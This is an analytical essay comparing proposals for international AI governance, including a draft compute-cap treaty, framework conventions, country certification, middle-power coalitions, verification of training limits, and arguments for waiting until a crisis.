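These limits were low even in 2025, when 50 to 100 existing models had used more than 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using those models. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Members would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters.

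The United States and China would have to join first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The two countries would form an executive council, each with a veto. Other states could join the treaty and recommend changes, but only the council could amend it. That would be hard to defend to people who object that two countries already decide about AI for everyone else.

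The veto also weakens enforcement. A member that suspects a hidden data centre can request an inspection, and the host must grant access within 24 hours of the council's approval. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory. If either did, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence services and on whistleblowers, who are offered asylum under the draft.

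States outside the treaty could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them, though they could rent monitored chips in member countries. If they tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the hardware. Members would promise not to retaliate against one another for such attacks.

A state outside the treaty would have made no such promise, and a strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed state could start a war. The legal basis for a strike is also doubtful. The draft relies on the UN Charter's right of self-defence, which refers to armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 as a precedent, but those strikes show only that states sometimes take such action.

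They admit that the treaty would mean giving up some of AI's benefits and the American lead, and that governments did not yet have the political will. They propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Start general and add protocols

A framework convention requires much less of states at first. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) describes a two-step process. States first agree on objectives, general duties and a standing conference of members. They then negotiate protocols, which are further treaties with specific rules. Usually only members of the convention can join its protocols.

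Villalobos and Maas compare a standing conference with negotiating a separate treaty on each problem. Separate treaties can be more detailed, but governments can leave inconvenient countries out of each new negotiation. A standing conference gives every member a place in later talks, so countries have a reason to join early.

States may sign the general part of a treaty and never agree on the rest. The Montreal Protocol followed the Vienna ozone convention after two and a half years, but states took five years to add the Kyoto Protocol to the 1992 climate convention, and it then took over seven years to enter into force. Villalobos and Maas therefore favour a hybrid that sets specific duties from the start wherever states already agree. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste did this by regulating shipments in detail and leaving liability to a later protocol.

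Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, apply the idea to catastrophic risk. Writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, they want states to negotiate a safety protocol alongside the convention. It would sort AI systems into four tiers:

- **Negligible risk:** no international rules.
- **Manageable risk:** developers and users need a licence, which national authorities could issue under common standards.
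- **Tolerable risk:** only a joint international laboratory may build and run the system, so that companies and countries don't race.
- **Unacceptable risk:** nobody may build it until better safeguards exist.

A core group could adopt the protocol first, though it should eventually apply to every country. Members would have to open relevant facilities to monitoring.

Deciding which tier a system belongs in is the difficult part. Cass-Beggs and colleagues point to nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a reactor core to be below one in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that chance from decades of data on pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, so two governments could put the same model in different tiers.

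A framework convention also puts little pressure on countries that don't join. They lose a say in later protocols, which may matter to Brazil or Kenya but would do little to persuade a government that doesn't want any protocol.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system with penalties for uncertified countries. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries, leaving each country to regulate its own companies. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

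Aviation already works roughly like this. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits how well each country oversees its airlines. The agency can't ground airlines itself, but the American regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country falls short of the agency's standards.

Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, a country might have to license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips to be certified. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that large rather than license them. In Trager and colleagues' scheme, auditors would check both a country's laws and whether its regulator enforces them. A small country could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

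Under the plan by Trager and colleagues, a country could lose its own certificate if it failed to restrict trade with uncertified countries. This rule is meant to address a problem with most agreements, whose members are tempted to leave the punishing to others because sanctions cost money. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one big market left, others could leave too.

A small group of countries could begin the plan without waiting for the United States and China to join. But the import ban would be very hard to apply to either of them. Programmers now write much of the world's software with American or Chinese models, so a strict ban would cover a huge range of products, and a loose one would put little pressure on anyone. The plan also leaves out AI that governments build for their armies and intelligence services, so a state could escape the rules by moving a project under military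 control. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to settle the organisation's structure within six months of a summit, but four summits later the organisation does not exist.

### A coalition of middle powers

Some recent plans would start without either superpower. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, made the political case for this at Davos in January 2026, saying that Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers". His plan is mainly for independence and includes no limits on AI.

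In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Alex Amadori, Andrea Miotti and colleagues propose a coalition whose members would ban dangerous AI development at home, stop selling AI hardware to countries outside the coalition and restrict imports of those countries' AI services. Members would respond to an attempt to build superintelligence with increasingly severe measures, and ultimately treat the attempt as a threat to their own security.

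Middle powers have some leverage, because chipmakers depend on ASML's machines from the Netherlands and on specialised memory from South Korea. But both countries rely on the United States for their defence and would expect retaliation if they used that leverage. Members of a middle-power coalition could inspect one another, but they would have no right to enter American or Chinese laboratories, where nearly all the training they worry about takes place. They also have little frontier development of their own to restrain.

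### How inspectors would check

All these designs depend on verification, though certification requires less verification by foreigners. A limit on training is easier to check than most limits on software because frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips, and few factories can make them. Scher and colleagues describe what verification was possible in late 2025.

| Task | Methods available | What was missing |
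|---|---|---|
| Find data centres | Satellite images, power use and public reports reveal sites with 100,000 H100s and probably those with 10,000 | A reliable way to find clusters of fewer than about 100 |
| Track new chips | Inspectors could follow chips from the few factories that make them | An international register of chips and owners |
| Tell training from ordinary use | Inspectors on site, cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic | Secure controls built into the chips |
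| Check what a finished model is doing | Companies' own monitoring for misuse | Evidence that such monitoring catches everything |
| Find banned research | Interviews, whistleblowers and auditors inside companies | A way to find a few people with ordinary computers |

Inspectors would check workloads by asking the operator to declare every job its chips had run, then rerunning a sample to see whether the results matched. Measurements of power and network traffic could show whether the chips had also done undeclared work. Another method is to connect the chips with slow cables, which makes large training runs impractical because they need chips to exchange data constantly. Running a finished model usually needs much less exchange. A new method of training across scattered chips could defeat this restriction, and the draft treaty bans research on such methods.

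Controls inside the chips could eventually make most inspection visits unnecessary. Scher and colleagues estimate that developing these controls would take two to five years, after which manufacturers would have to replace or retrofit the chips already in use. Until then, a treaty would need inspectors with continuous physical access to the chips, or the owners would have to switch them off.

Nuclear inspectors already work under similar conditions. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals in place at nuclear sites. But Trager and colleagues report a widespread belief that some states used the agency to learn nuclear secrets. Likewise, an inspector who can rerun an AI company's training job can learn how the company trains its models.

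### Why a fixed limit loses force

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) later estimated that it falls to about a sixth each year.

At the higher rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take a sixth as many next year and a thirty-sixth as many, about 2.8 × 10²², the year after. The difference matters most for clusters small enough to escape monitoring. Sixteen H100s take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

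| A model that takes 10²⁴ operations today | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| Operations needed in two years | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Time on 16 H100s in two years | 81 days | 20 days |
| Time until it needs no approval | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

As algorithms improve, developers who obey the limit can also train more capable models. After 2.6 years of sixfold annual gains, a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 10²⁶ now. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ operations, and that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in what models can do. These rates are averages over many kinds of improvement, some of which may help large runs more than small ones, so the table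 is only a rough guide.

The draft treaty lets its technical body lower the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the council must agree to keep the change. But with lower limits, inspectors would have to look for smaller clusters. To keep pace with two years of sixfold annual gains, the threshold would have to fall from 16 chips to less than half a chip, and inspectors would have to search people's homes.

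For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. The ban is the most intrusive part of their plan, and they say they are not excited about it. About 5,000 researchers work at the leading companies, few enough to keep track of. The line between banned and permitted research would be harder to police, since a faster way to train a medical model may also work for a chatbot. If the ban failed, the limits on computing would fail a few years later.

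### Leicht's case for waiting

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues in his March 2025 essay *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that plans like these misunderstand the problem. He thinks the governments that matter don't want an agreement, whereas the plans' designers assume that governments want one and need a clever enough text.

The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so it needs little from other countries on AI. It would view any Chinese proposal with suspicion, and other countries would hesitate to support one for fear of losing American chips and models. Both powers increasingly regard their best models as strategic secrets, which makes inspection risky for them even if it works technically. In his view, middle powers lack the leverage and expertise to push the United States and China, and their proposals look like attempts to catch up.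 ASML's position suggests he understates their leverage, though nobody has yet tried to use it for this purpose.

Even if governments agreed today, he expects the agreement to collapse during the negotiations. Officials might begin with deepfakes and copyright and end with weapons. Each time leaders realised that AI mattered more than they had thought, they would reopen what their officials had settled. The EU's AI Act nearly collapsed in this way when a technical law on product safety became a political fight over Europe's economy.

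His historical example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The naval race went on for years after the First World War despite its cost, and ended only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. He expects AI agreements to come about in the same way, after an attack or an expensive arms race has changed what governments want. Because he expects leaders to settle these agreements in a hurry and keep them narrow, he wants researchers to teach more governments about AI beforehand and to prepare short, separable measures that leaders could adopt quickly at a crisis meeting.

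Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) similarly concluded a year later that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. Events since then mostly support Leicht. The United States has rejected global governance outright, and the firmest result of its talks with China is a very narrow agreement on a channel for handling incidents.

Scher and colleagues reply that waiting could make a later agreement much harder. If a developer has already trained a dangerous model, inspectors must control its use as well as any new training, which is more intrusive. Chips will also have spread to more places, and governments may have built secret data centres. They fear that, with superintelligence, the crisis that changes governments' minds could kill everyone. Cass-Beggs and colleagues add that some bargains are easier to strike early. For example, countries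 may be more willing to promise to share the profits of AI before they know who will earn them.

The two sides agree more about what to do now than their conclusions suggest. Scher and colleagues also want a text ready for when leaders decide to act, and they expect the contents of their draft to be divided among several agreements. Leicht warns that rushed treaties can be disastrous, citing Versailles. They disagree mainly about how much warning there will be. Leicht's approach could work well if AI causes a series of limited disasters first, but it doesn't address the possibility that the first disaster leaves no chance to respond.

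### One treaty or many bodies

In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick object to the idea that one institution could govern AI. They expect a "regime complex", a set of overlapping bodies with no single authority above them. Climate policy has such a complex, made up of treaties, a scientific panel, development banks, funds, and groups of cities and companies.

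They give three reasons why this suits AI. First, the tasks are very different, and a body good at explaining the science to governments may be bad at limiting weapons. Second, membership can vary, so that every country helps decide how to share AI's benefits while a few capable ones work on testing, with companies taking part where they are needed. Third, the bodies can start with non-binding texts instead of waiting years for a treaty, and revise them as the technology changes. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, likewise argue that only a distributed network can respond to the pace of AI.

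Klein and Patrick acknowledge that without anyone in charge, bodies duplicate some work and neglect the rest, and governments become harder to hold to account. Countries can also choose the forum with the weakest requirements, or create a rival one. Klein and Patrick cite cyberspace as a warning of how far disagreement among major powers can fragment the rules.

Villalobos and Maas think a framework convention could fix some of this by bringing scattered efforts under shared objectives while leaving separate problems to separate protocols. The convention would be compatible with much of what Klein and Patrick want, since a testing network and a fund for poorer countries could continue alongside it.

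A cap on training is harder to reconcile with overlapping bodies. If three forums each set their own limit, a developer can train in a country bound only by the most lenient one. Klein and Patrick's approach works best where a gap in one country does limited harm to the others, as with technical standards or access to computing. Scher and colleagues need one limit that applies everywhere, because a single gap could allow the danger they are worried about.
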